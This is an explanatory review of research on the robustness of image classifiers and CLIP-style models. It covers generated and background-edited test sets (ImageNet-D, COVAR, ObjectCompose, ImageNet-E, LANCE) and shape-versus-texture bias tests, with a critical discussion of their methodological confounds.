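The largest improvement in the paper came from training on the generator's output. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small classifier, for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) on each of three training sets. The first was the regular ImageNet training set. The second added 111,098 extra ImageNet images, and the third instead added the same number of "easy" generated images, which the surrogates had classified correctly. The two added sets had the same number of images per class.

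| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Easy generated pictures | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

Training on the generated pictures more than tripled this small network's accuracy on ImageNet-D, taking it past CLIP ViT-B/16, which had scored 21.9%. Easy pictures were enough to produce this gain, as the network never saw the hard ones during training.

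This result has two possible explanations. The network may have learned to recognise a spatula whatever its surface or surroundings. Or it may have adapted to how Stable Diffusion draws things, which would help just as much because the training and test images come from the same generator and from prompts built on the same lists. The training set may well include an easy image of a plunger on a badminton court while the test set includes a hard one.

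ObjectNet consists of real photographs, so results on it give some idea of how much of the gain came from familiarity with the generator. Training on the generated pictures raised ObjectNet accuracy by 4.6 points, and training on the extra ImageNet photographs raised it by 3.3. The advantage of generated over real training pictures was therefore 1.3 points on ObjectNet, compared with 17 on ImageNet-D. Most of the gain seems to have come from familiarity with the generator, with a small real benefit on top. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, which wasn't part of the prompts, so it may understate what the network learned about backgrounds.

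Newer image generators wouldn't necessarily do better. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on pictures from a series of text-to-image models and tested them on real photographs. Accuracy tended to fall as the generators became more recent, even though their pictures look better. Those classifiers learned from generated pictures alone, whereas Zhang and colleagues mixed theirs with ImageNet, so the result may not apply to their method.

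### Later models

The CLIP models in these tables date from 2021 and the chat models from 2023 and early 2024. Few ImageNet-D scores have been published for newer models. Sahota (2025), in *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, tested AIMv2, an image encoder trained to predict the next patches of an image and then its accompanying text. The version tested, which can do zero-shot classification, scored 41.92%. In the same tutorial, published by a software company, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.07%, compared with 21.61% in the original paper. This gap of about 3.5 points for the same model suggests that scores depend on details of the set-up.

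AIMv2's score is about twice that of the CLIP models. It could be a much better encoder, or, like model B in the example above, it could just make different mistakes from the surrogates. Measuring its accuracy on the unfiltered pool would distinguish these explanations. CLIP had the second kind of advantage on ImageNet-A, which was filtered with a ResNet-50.

Today's best chat models would probably do much better than LLaVA on ImageNet-D, but the closest evidence comes from a different test. *LAION-C* (Li et al., 2025) tested recent models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, on synthetic distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data. The distortions were still a serious challenge, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Nobody has compared models with people in this way on ImageNet-D, where the human workers only confirmed a label given in the question.

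## Photographs edited to have new backgrounds

ImageNet-D's low scores came largely from the choice of pictures. Researchers can avoid that problem by editing real photographs without discarding the ones that are easy for models. They start with a photograph whose label they know, use a generative editor to replace the scene behind the object, and compare a model's answers on the two versions. If the edit changes only the background, the drop in accuracy shows how much the background mattered.

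CLIP models usually lose 7 to 24 percentage points of accuracy in these tests, and more when someone optimises the background to cause errors. But some of that loss comes from the editing tools, which often redraw part of the object too.

### COVAR

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduced a test set called COVAR ("controlled variants"). It is built from 50 photographs of each of 33 ImageNet classes, including African elephants, slugs, dishwashers and suspension bridges. Emu2, an image-editing model, placed each subject in front of each of 20 backgrounds, such as a railway track, a snowy landscape, a living room and a city at night, producing 33,000 pictures. All the classes share the same backgrounds, so the pairings range from ordinary (a polar bear in snow) to absurd (a dishwasher in the ocean).

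When CLIP ViT-B/16 had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its accuracy was 52.2% on the edited photographs, an average of 23.78 points lower than on the originals. Its accuracy on the originals must therefore have been about 76%.

The drop in accuracy varied widely between classes. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams). Distinctiveness can be only part of the explanation. A warplane is easy to recognize against any background, and a slug may be hard to recognize without a damp leaf under it, but chimpanzees have several lookalikes among the ImageNet classes and were still classified about as well as before. Other CLIP models mostly struggled with the same classes, though barn spider accuracy fell by about 20% for ViT-B/16 and about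 80% for ViT-B/32.

Agarwal and colleagues also collected the most frequent predictions for each background. For railway tracks these were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". The last two aren't among the 33 classes, so those answers were wrong. Other entries are weaker evidence. For example, "Arabian camel" is the top answer for deserts, but camels are one of the classes and some of the desert pictures do show them.

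### Which part of the picture drove the answer

A drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the new background caused the model's errors. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that earlier work on CounterAnimal, a set of natural photographs sorted by background, had overestimated the effect of backgrounds. They developed an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to a prediction.

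The method first takes the encoder's image patches and groups those with similar vectors into clusters (seven in the examples they show), so that one cluster might cover the sand and another the animal. It then hides one cluster at a time. In every layer of the network, it sets the attention paid to those patches to zero, which stops the rest of the network from using them. If $s$ is the original similarity between the picture and the class description, and $s_k$ is the similarity with cluster $k$ hidden, the weight of that cluster is

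$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

In one example, CLIP labels a barn spider on a beach as a crab. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the image's similarity to "crab" is 0.28. Hiding the sand lowers it to 0.22, hiding the spider lowers it to 0.26, and hiding the sky leaves it unchanged. The sand then gets 75% of the weight and the spider 25%.

A test of the method replaced its highest-weighted pixels with noise, a few at a time. CLIP's accuracy fell faster than when any of the rival methods tested chose the pixels, so the highlighted regions seem to be ones that CLIP uses.

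The next step is to sort the errors. A segmentation model, GroundedSAM, outlines the foreground. The outline includes every foreground object, so a bucket next to an animal doesn't count as background. An error counts as background-driven if the weights fall mainly outside the outline. For the remaining errors, GPT-4o receives the names of the correct and predicted classes and judges whether people would confuse them by sight. If so, the error counts as fine-grained, as when a siamang is labelled as a chimpanzee.

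The resulting percentages must be shares of a model's errors, not of all pictures, because background-driven and fine-grained errors add up to 64.5% for one ViT-B/32 that got only 44.2% of the pictures wrong. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on the new backgrounds, 15.6% of errors were background-driven, up from 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 43.7% were fine-grained. In most of the other 41%, the model presumably relied on the foreground but still chose a class that looks quite different.

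ViT-B/16 was wrong on 47.8% of the edited pictures, so it made background-driven errors on about 7.5% of all edited pictures. Its accuracy fell by 23.8 points. Even if it had made none of the background-driven errors on the original pictures, they would explain less than a third of that drop.

This doesn't rule out the background as the cause, because the method measures only what supports the wrong answer and can't detect lost support for the right one. Agarwal and colleagues show a photograph that CLIP correctly labels "water ouzel" because of the surrounding water. If an editor removes the water, CLIP may rely on the bird itself and choose another small, dark bird. That would count as a fine-grained error, even though the change of background caused it. The other possible explanation is that the editor damaged the birds' appearance in the photographs.

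### Model size, training data and patch size

Agarwal and colleagues ran 18 CLIP-style models on COVAR. The table shows results for 13 of them, in per cent. The letters B, L, H and bigG indicate model size, from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives background-driven errors as a share of all pictures.

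| Training data | Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ViT-B/32 | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| OpenAI | ViT-L/14 | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-B/32 | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-B/16 | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-L/14 | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
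| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-H/14 | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 |
| DFN-2B | ViT-L/14 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 6.4 |
| DFN-5B | ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| WebLI | SigLIP2 B/32 | 54.8 | 36.0 | 16.3 |
| WebLI | SigLIP2 B/16, 384 pixels | 64.1 | 19.8 | 7.1 |

Larger models were more accurate on the edited pictures, but they didn't make noticeably fewer background-driven errors. Among the three LAION models, these errors occurred on between 6.5% and 6.8% of pictures. The comparison covers only accuracy on the edited pictures, so it can't show whether larger models lose less accuracy when backgrounds are changed.

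Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models trained on curated data, such as DataComp, rely less on the background, but their figures give this mixed support at best. Among the ViT-L/14 models, the two trained on curated collections (DataComp and DFN) have 15.7% background-driven errors, compared with 16.9% for LAION and 17.1% for OpenAI. DataComp's ViT-B/16 is also slightly ahead of OpenAI's. But its ViT-B/32 has 23.6% against 14.0% for OpenAI's, a gap several times larger than any in DataComp's favour, so curation alone doesn't reliably reduce reliance on the background.

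The claim that smaller patches consistently help has a similar problem. Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches lowers the background-driven share for DataComp and SigLIP2 but raises it from 14.0% to 15.6% for OpenAI's models. The attribution method also works patch by patch, so it is coarser for models with large patches. A ViT-B/32 divides a picture 256 pixels wide into only 64 patches, and a cluster could easily include both the edge of the object and some scenery. But coarse measurement can't explain everything, because OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has even fewer patches and the lowest background-driven share of all 18 models.

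COVAR also includes 11 other versions of each edited picture, such as flipped, rotated and cropped ones. ViT-B/16 did worst on the versions that shrink the object inside a larger scene. Its accuracy fell to 25.0%, and background-driven errors rose to 33.9% of its errors, or about a quarter of these pictures. Accuracy was almost as low on views from a new angle, at 26.1%, but the background-driven share of errors barely changed. Backgrounds seem to mislead CLIP most when the object is small, although a tiny object also gives the attribution method very few patches to work with.

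### Repainting only the background

Emu2 edits the background by following an instruction. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) controlled the edit more tightly. A segmentation model outlined the object, and an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion repainted only the area outside the outline, following a text prompt.

Malik and colleagues used 5,505 photographs from 582 ImageNet classes. They began with 30,000 that a group of seven ordinary classifiers mostly got right, then removed those without a clear boundary between object and background and those with a poor outline. The seven classifiers therefore start near 100% accuracy and can only fall. No CLIP model was used in the selection, so it's unfair to compare the classifiers' drops with CLIP's.

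The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for seven CLIP models and seven EVA-CLIP models. EVA-CLIP is a newer family with changes that make large-scale training more stable. Malik and colleagues use "texture" to mean patterns in the background; the object's own surface is unchanged.

| New background | How they prompted for it | CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | – | 79.1 | 93.3 |
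| Class name | A picture of the class | 82.9 | 93.0 |
| Caption | A description of the original photograph | 72.2 | 85.1 |
| Colour | A vivid background (worst of four prompts) | 61.2 | 83.4 |
| Pattern | A textured background (worst of four prompts) | 59.8 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial (1,000 photographs) | A caption, then optimised to cause errors | 32.9 | 64.2 |

To make the adversarial backgrounds, a program adjusted the prompt's vector and the half-finished picture over 30 rounds so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would fail. That classifier's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 2.0%. The program did not use CLIP, but the CLIP models' average accuracy on the same pictures also fell, by about 45 points from 77.4%. These backgrounds are a worst case that nobody would come across by chance.

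The colour and pattern scores are for the worst of four prompts, so they exaggerate the drop a little. Averaged over all four, CLIP scores about 64% on colours and 63% on patterns, a typical drop of 15 or 16 points. Even a strikingly simple prompt, asking for a vivid red background, was enough to bring the average CLIP model down to 64.5%.

A measurement by Malik and colleagues helps explain why red does so much harm. When they blanked out the background of the original photographs, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.3%. When they blanked out the object instead, CLIP still named the right class 20.1% of the time, with hundreds of classes to choose from. Ordinary backgrounds evidently contain a lot of information about the object. Removing that information lowers accuracy by about 14 points, and putting a vivid colour in its place lowers it by only four more.

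This fits the COVAR result. In both studies, most of the accuracy loss seems to come from removing helpful backgrounds, and a smaller part from adding backgrounds that suggest a wrong answer. The comparison is rough because a cut-out on a blank background also looks odd, which may itself lower accuracy. Using the background is reasonable, since water is decent evidence for a water ouzel and a model that ignored it would probably do worse on ordinary photographs. It becomes a weakness when a user needs to recognise objects in any setting.

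Two of the prompts give some idea of what repainting does by itself. A caption of the original photograph should produce roughly the same scene again, but CLIP still lost 6.9 points, so part of the loss on stranger backgrounds likely comes from the repainting. Prompting with the class name raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.8 points. Malik and colleagues suggest that this happens because the generator uses a CLIP text encoder, a suspicion that also applies to ImageNet-D. The generator also painted clues to the object's class into the scene. With the object blanked out, accuracy on these pictures was 34.6%, compared with 20.1% on the originals.

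The wording of the class descriptions also matters. The largest EVA-CLIP model fell from 95.84% to 88.33% on the vivid backgrounds. Malik and colleagues recovered more than half of that loss, reaching 92.95%, by mentioning the vivid background in the descriptions, without changing the image encoder.

Larger models lost less on coloured backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/32 dropped 22.5 points, CLIP ViT-L/14 dropped 17.2, and the largest EVA-CLIP model dropped 7.5. Training matters as well as size, since the smallest EVA-CLIP model, a ViT-B/16, dropped 14.0 points while the CLIP ViT-B/16 dropped 18.5. But on the milder caption backgrounds, the order among CLIP models reverses, with ViT-B/32 dropping 6.2 points and ViT-L/14 dropping 9.5.

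Malik and colleagues also tested BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model and can write captions. They compared its captions for the original and edited pictures using a CLIP similarity score. The score was 0.84 for caption backgrounds, 0.66 for colours, 0.67 for patterns and 0.62 for adversarial backgrounds. These scores are a poor measure of errors, because a correct caption should change when the scene does. Some of the printed examples are more worrying, because BLIP-2 no longer names the object. Tests that ask a chat model directly what the object is could measure how often that happens.

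### Edits that change the object

Tests that edit backgrounds assume that the edited picture still shows the same object, which is harder to check than whether the model's answers are right. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) include a similar condition in their definition of a failure in *SEFAR*, a method for testing the vision models in cars and Mars rovers. Applied to background edits, their definition would count a failure only if the model was right about the original, the edited picture still shows the object, and the model is now wrong.

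In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) used BLIP-2 to caption each photograph and a language model to change one thing in the caption, such as the background, the subject or an adjective. They then used Stable Diffusion to redraw the photograph to match the new caption. On 15 ImageNet classes chosen because models rely on context to recognise them, CLIP's accuracy fell from 56.25% to 48.27% across all types of edit. They found that background edits changed the models' confidence the most.

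The researchers included a control to check whether the editing process itself damaged the photographs. When Stable Diffusion reconstructed the photographs without any edit, CLIP scored 55.90%, almost the same as on the originals. The researchers also asked 15 people to rate 50 of the edited pictures, and the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. But the reconstruction shows only that encoding and redrawing a photograph is harmless when nothing is supposed to change. The ratings don't rule out damage either, because "dog" can still be a plausible label after the editor has altered the dog's face.

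Malik and colleagues found that LANCE's background edits also changed the objects. They ran the edits on 1,000 of their own photographs and then masked the background in both versions, which would have left identical images if only the background had changed. The average accuracy of seven ImageNet-trained classifiers fell from 84.35% on the masked originals to 71.57% on the masked edits.

| Seven ImageNet classifiers, average | Originals | LANCE edits | Drop |
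|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.71 | 85.38 | 12.33 |
| Background masked | 84.35 | 71.57 | 12.78 |

The drop is just as large with the background hidden, so changes to the objects could account for LANCE's entire effect on these photographs. But the two drops aren't strictly comparable, because masked pictures are harder to classify even before editing, and a mask could cut into the object if the editor moved it slightly. Malik and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and none of the seven classifiers was a CLIP model. Even so, these problems don't easily explain a 13-point loss on pictures that were supposed to be identical.

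It also casts doubt on the finding that background edits do the most harm. In the human study by Prabhu and colleagues, background edits scored lowest for success, at 3.3 out of 5, because the editor sometimes changed the wrong region. These failed edits may be part of the reason background changes hurt the models most.

Automatic quality checks can make this worse. LANCE used CLIP similarity to tune its edits, favouring pictures that changed in the direction of the new caption. *Object-Aware Background-Controlled Editing via Weighted Velocity Guidance* (2026) warns that an editor can score well on whole-image CLIP similarity by changing everything when the instruction called for a local edit. Newer editors still have the underlying problem. In one example from that paper, an editor told to turn a car into a train also altered the road and surrounding scene.

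ObjectCompose does better on this point. Malik and colleagues outlined the objects again after editing and compared the new outlines with the originals. The overlap was above 0.8 (1 is a perfect match) in about 90% of pictures with colour and pattern backgrounds, which caused the large drops, but in only 65% of those with class-name backgrounds. The generator sometimes extended small objects into the scenery, and prompting it with the object's name presumably made this more likely.

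In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) generated new backgrounds for 4,352 photographs of animals with existing outlines. To preserve the animal, the program pasted the original back, with a matching amount of noise, at every step as the generator turned noise into a new background. As one control, they added noise to the background and removed it again without asking for any change. The table shows accuracy drops, in percentage points, for zero-shot CLIP and for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet's labels.

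| Background | CLIP, zero-shot | ViT-B, ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Control (redrawn, no change requested) | 4.88 | 0.83 |
| Simpler | 11.56 | 5.32 |
| More complex | 15.28 | 8.43 |
| Random | 20.09 | 10.98 |
| Adversarial | 36.14 | 26.60 |

CLIP lost almost five points on the control, a redrawing that was meant to change nothing. Li and colleagues call the control's effect negligible, which is fair for the ViT-B but not for CLIP. If we subtract the control, the drop on more complex backgrounds is 10.4 points for CLIP and 7.6 for the ViT-B, so CLIP's disadvantage shrinks from about seven points to about three. CLIP still does worse than an ordinary classifier, which is surprising given its large advantage on natural shifts.

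The choice of photographs has a large effect too. When Malik and colleagues applied ImageNet-E's edits for more complex backgrounds to their own easy photographs, the average CLIP model lost 4.1 points instead of 15.3. The models and animals differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the drop measured in any one of these studies clearly isn't a fixed property of CLIP.

COVAR has weaker safeguards against damage to the objects than either of these sets. Agarwal and colleagues instructed Emu2 to edit only the background and keep the subject intact, and they assume that only background pixels changed as a result. They checked GroundedSAM's outlines against existing ones on unedited ImageNet photographs and found an average overlap of 0.93. This validates the outlines used to sort the errors, but it doesn't show whether the objects survived editing intact. They report no comparison with masked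 backgrounds, no control without a change, and no human check of the labels. The 23.8-point drop therefore combines the effect of new backgrounds with that of an unknown amount of damage to the objects.

Copying the object instead of redrawing it would remove most of this uncertainty. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) does this to make training pictures. It uses two outlines for each object, one to keep scenery out of the cut-out and the other to remove all traces of the object from the old scene. The resulting pictures can look pasted together, which is why Li and colleagues had avoided the technique.

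A related experiment leaves the original scene in place and adds something to it. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) describes pasting a picture of a second object into ImageNet photographs. The researchers measured how often the two concepts occur together in CLIP's training data, relative to chance:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

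CLIP's accuracy on the main object rose with this quantity (correlation 0.75) and was about 10 points higher for familiar pairings than for unfamiliar ones. Because no generator redrew the main object, this is cleaner evidence that unfamiliar surroundings alone can cause errors. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger models, but further training on pictures edited the same way reduced it to one point.

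## Images whose shape and texture point to different classes

An older and better-known test than editing the background is to change the object's surface, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. A model that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. Among answers that match one of the two, people choose the shape 96% of the time, CLIP's larger vision transformers about 60%, and most chat models between 53% and 74%. Because these figures leave out all other answers, a model can have a high shape percentage and still fail to recognise most objects with a strange surface.

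### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues introduced the test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are the older family of image networks that includes ResNet-50. The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes such as cats, clocks and trucks. They also collected 48 textures, three per class. For animals, these were usually patches of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so their textures showed many copies of the object, such as a crowd of bottles.

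A style-transfer program then combined objects with textures. It adjusts an image until its features in a neural network match the layout of the object picture's features and the overall statistics of the texture picture's features. This produced 1,280 images, including 80 whose shape and texture belong to the same class. In the other 1,200, shape and texture point to different classes.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

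$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, the ResNet-50's top three guesses were an Indian elephant, an indri (a kind of lemur) and a black swan.

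The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Two invented models show how much this can matter:

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | Images matched to the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 720 | 240 | 240 | 75% | 60% |
| Model B | 180 | 60 | 960 | 75% | 15% |

Both models have a shape bias of 75%, but model A recognises four times as many objects. The last column, which we can call shape accuracy, is more useful for anyone who wants a cat with a strange surface labelled as a cat. It equals the shape bias multiplied by the share of answers that match either the shape or the texture.

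### CLIP models and the chat models built on them

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave 19 chat models the test as a multiple-choice question with all 16 classes as options. They also tested many of the models' image encoders separately with zero-shot classification. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The last three columns are calculated from the published shape bias and accuracy, and may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

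| Model | Image encoder | Shape bias | Shape | Texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | – | 22.3 | 15 | 52 | 33 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | – | 20.8 | 15 | 57 | 28 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | – | 59.8 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 64.1 | 51 | 29 | 20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 56.0 | 41 | 32 | 26 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | – | 66.4 | 58 | 29 | 13 |
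| InstructBLIP, Vicuna 7B | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 73.8 | 53 | 19 | 28 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | Its own, 6 billion parameters | 68.3 | 61 | 28 | 11 |

A chat model's shape bias is usually close to that of its encoder. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 chat models with their encoders and found a statistically significant difference in only four, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher in the chat model. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise even when a model gives fewer shape answers. InstructBLIP had the largest increase, but it matches the shape on fewer images than its encoder does (53% against 58%). Its shape bias is higher only because its texture answers fell even more.

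Some of the answers in the last column aren't visual mistakes. GPT-4V, for example, refused to answer about 10% of the questions, and the researchers counted any reply they couldn't match to an option as wrong.

Chat models with the same encoder don't always make the same choices, so the encoder evidently passes on information about both shape and texture. The language model then seems to select one of the two. Gavrikov and colleagues examined the answer probabilities of three models and found that nearly all the probability went to a single option. LLaVA-NeXT 7B ranked the shape class and the texture class as its two most likely answers in only 17.7% of cases. A model that gave both cues similar weight would presumably have ranked those two classes highest.

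Training on captions doesn't guarantee a preference for shape. CLIP's ResNet-50 follows texture about as often as the ResNet-50 trained on labels, although *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance moved ordinary classifiers towards shape on a similar test. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Tu and colleagues, found a strong shape bias even in CLIP models with convolutional encoders. The two CLIP results may differ because of the encoder's design. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), a CLIP model built on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, came close to the vision transformer's shape bias, but that was only 46.4%. Measured values for CLIP therefore vary considerably between studies.

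Larger models don't reliably have a higher shape bias. The large CLIP model ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 54%, while the smaller ViT-B/32, trained on the same 80 million image-caption pairs, had 63%. The largest EVA-CLIP model that Gavrikov and colleagues tested was less shape-biased than a smaller one, but its answers matched either the shape or the texture class slightly more often.

Further training can also change the shape bias with little effect on accuracy. Extra training on ImageNet's labels lowered the shape bias of a CLIP ViT-L/14 from 59.8% to 32.1%, while the share of answers matching either cue fell by only one percentage point. Tu and colleagues found the same tendency across a larger group of CLIP models.

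### Steering with a prompt

A chat model takes instructions, so a user can ask it to pay attention to shape. Gavrikov and colleagues tried "Identify the primary shape in the image" and the same sentence with "texture". The texture prompt had more effect than the shape prompt, which often made little difference. This suggests that the models favour shape by default but can still use texture.

A language model then searched for better prompts by repeatedly proposing one and receiving the resulting shape bias and accuracy. The search moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias from its default of 68% to as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little change in the share of answers that matched either cue. If that share stayed at 89%, the best shape prompt raised shape accuracy from 61% to about 64%. This small gain may be even smaller on new images because the search used the test images.

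Instructions also have a limited effect on people's shape bias, which fell only from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture.

Changing the picture shifts shape bias much more than changing the prompt does. Adding random noise, which wipes out fine texture, raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias from 59% to 89.5%. Cutting the picture into small squares and shuffling them lowered it to 8.4%. Both changes reduced overall accuracy, but moderate noise raised shape accuracy, so the model could recognise some of these shapes once the misleading texture was weaker.

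### What the conflict images contain

The test assumes that each image combines one class's shape with another's texture, with both about equally visible. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that many of the images don't meet this condition, mainly because the textures carry shape information. Someone who sees a truck covered in little bottles and answers "bottle" may have recognised the outline of a bottle. Across classes, ImageNet models' accuracy on the stylised textures also correlated with their accuracy on pure shape pictures, such as silhouettes. This shouldn't happen if the textures contain no shape.

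One cue also often obscures the other. Elephant skin over a keyboard hides the keys, and a bear made of clock texture is nearly invisible. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of such images, and the participants got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Geirhos and colleagues had noted in 2018 that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

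The 96% figure for humans may be a little high for another reason. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes. This could have nudged anyone who was unsure towards answering by shape.

The elephant skin also covers the whole picture, including the background. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the texture behind the object to white and measured the models' preferences again. Their method, which comes from research on how children learn words, has no class names. It uses three images: an anchor, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. If $v_a$, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their vectors, the model has chosen shape when

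$$\cos(v_a, v_s) > \cos(v_a, v_t)$$

The calculation includes every trial. When the texture covered the whole image, CLIP ViT-B/16 chose texture far more often than shape. With a white background, it chose shape in 70 to 80% of trials, and every other model tested also switched to choosing shape more often than texture.

With this method, even an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights showed a fairly strong preference for shape, perhaps because identical outlines in the same position share so many pixels. But when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, the models still chose shape more than half the time. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the main finding using the original scoring, again by masking the texture in the background. So a good part of what researchers have called texture bias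 is probably an effect of the background.

Limiting the answers to 16 classes can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, as removing "cushion" from the list did for the knitted backpack. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary CNNs chose the shape's class for 20% of images when limited to the short list, but for only 4% when they could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### A test with separate shape and texture pictures

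Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, that doesn't mix the two cues. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each class has 300 source photographs. For the shape classes, a program draws the object's contours as white lines on black. For the texture classes, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them, which removes the outline. People identified 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures.

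The model ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes for each picture. If the correct class has rank $r_i$ for picture $i$, the model's sensitivity to a cue over $N$ pictures is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct first choice contributes 1 to the score, a correct second choice 0.5 and a correct hundredth choice 0.01. Kim and colleagues report separate sensitivity scores for shape and texture, so readers can tell whether a model uses both cues well or neither. They also calculate shape preference by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two scores.

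The old and new scores can disagree completely. These four models are all ResNet-50s and differ only in their training:

| Training | Shape bias, conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Modern recipe with mixed images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet plus repainted ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |

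Adversarial training means training on pictures altered by adversarial attacks. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that shape bias rises steadily with the strength of this training, and called this a big step towards human behaviour. On the new test, however, the model with strong adversarial training is worse at recognising shapes than the standard model. The modern training recipe, which blends training pictures, greatly improves shape recognition, but its shape bias on the conflict images looks slightly lower than before.

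There is less evidence for CLIP-style models. Kim and colleagues tested three vision transformers from OpenCLIP, and all three showed a clear preference for shape on the new test. Only one had a statistically significant preference on the conflict images. The models that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more sensitive to both cues. These scores come from new classifiers fitted to the encoders' features with ImageNet's labels, so they are weak evidence about zero-shot classification. The study included no chat models, so chat models' results on the older test still have all of that test's problems.

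The new test isn't neutral either. It compares shape recognition for hourglasses with texture recognition for strawberries, so the balance between shape and texture depends on which classes the researchers picked. When they used less distinctive classes, training methods designed to encourage the use of shape no longer had a significant effect on the preference score. White outlines on black also resemble drawings, which CLIP handles unusually well, so they could account for some of the OpenCLIP models' preference for shape.

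### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in ordinary photographs, rather than making shape and texture conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mostly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. The table shows accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

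| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ViT, ImageNet classifier | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

CLIP's results were closest to people's on every change. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50's supposed texture bias is really a reliance on local shape, such as the outlines of an object's parts.

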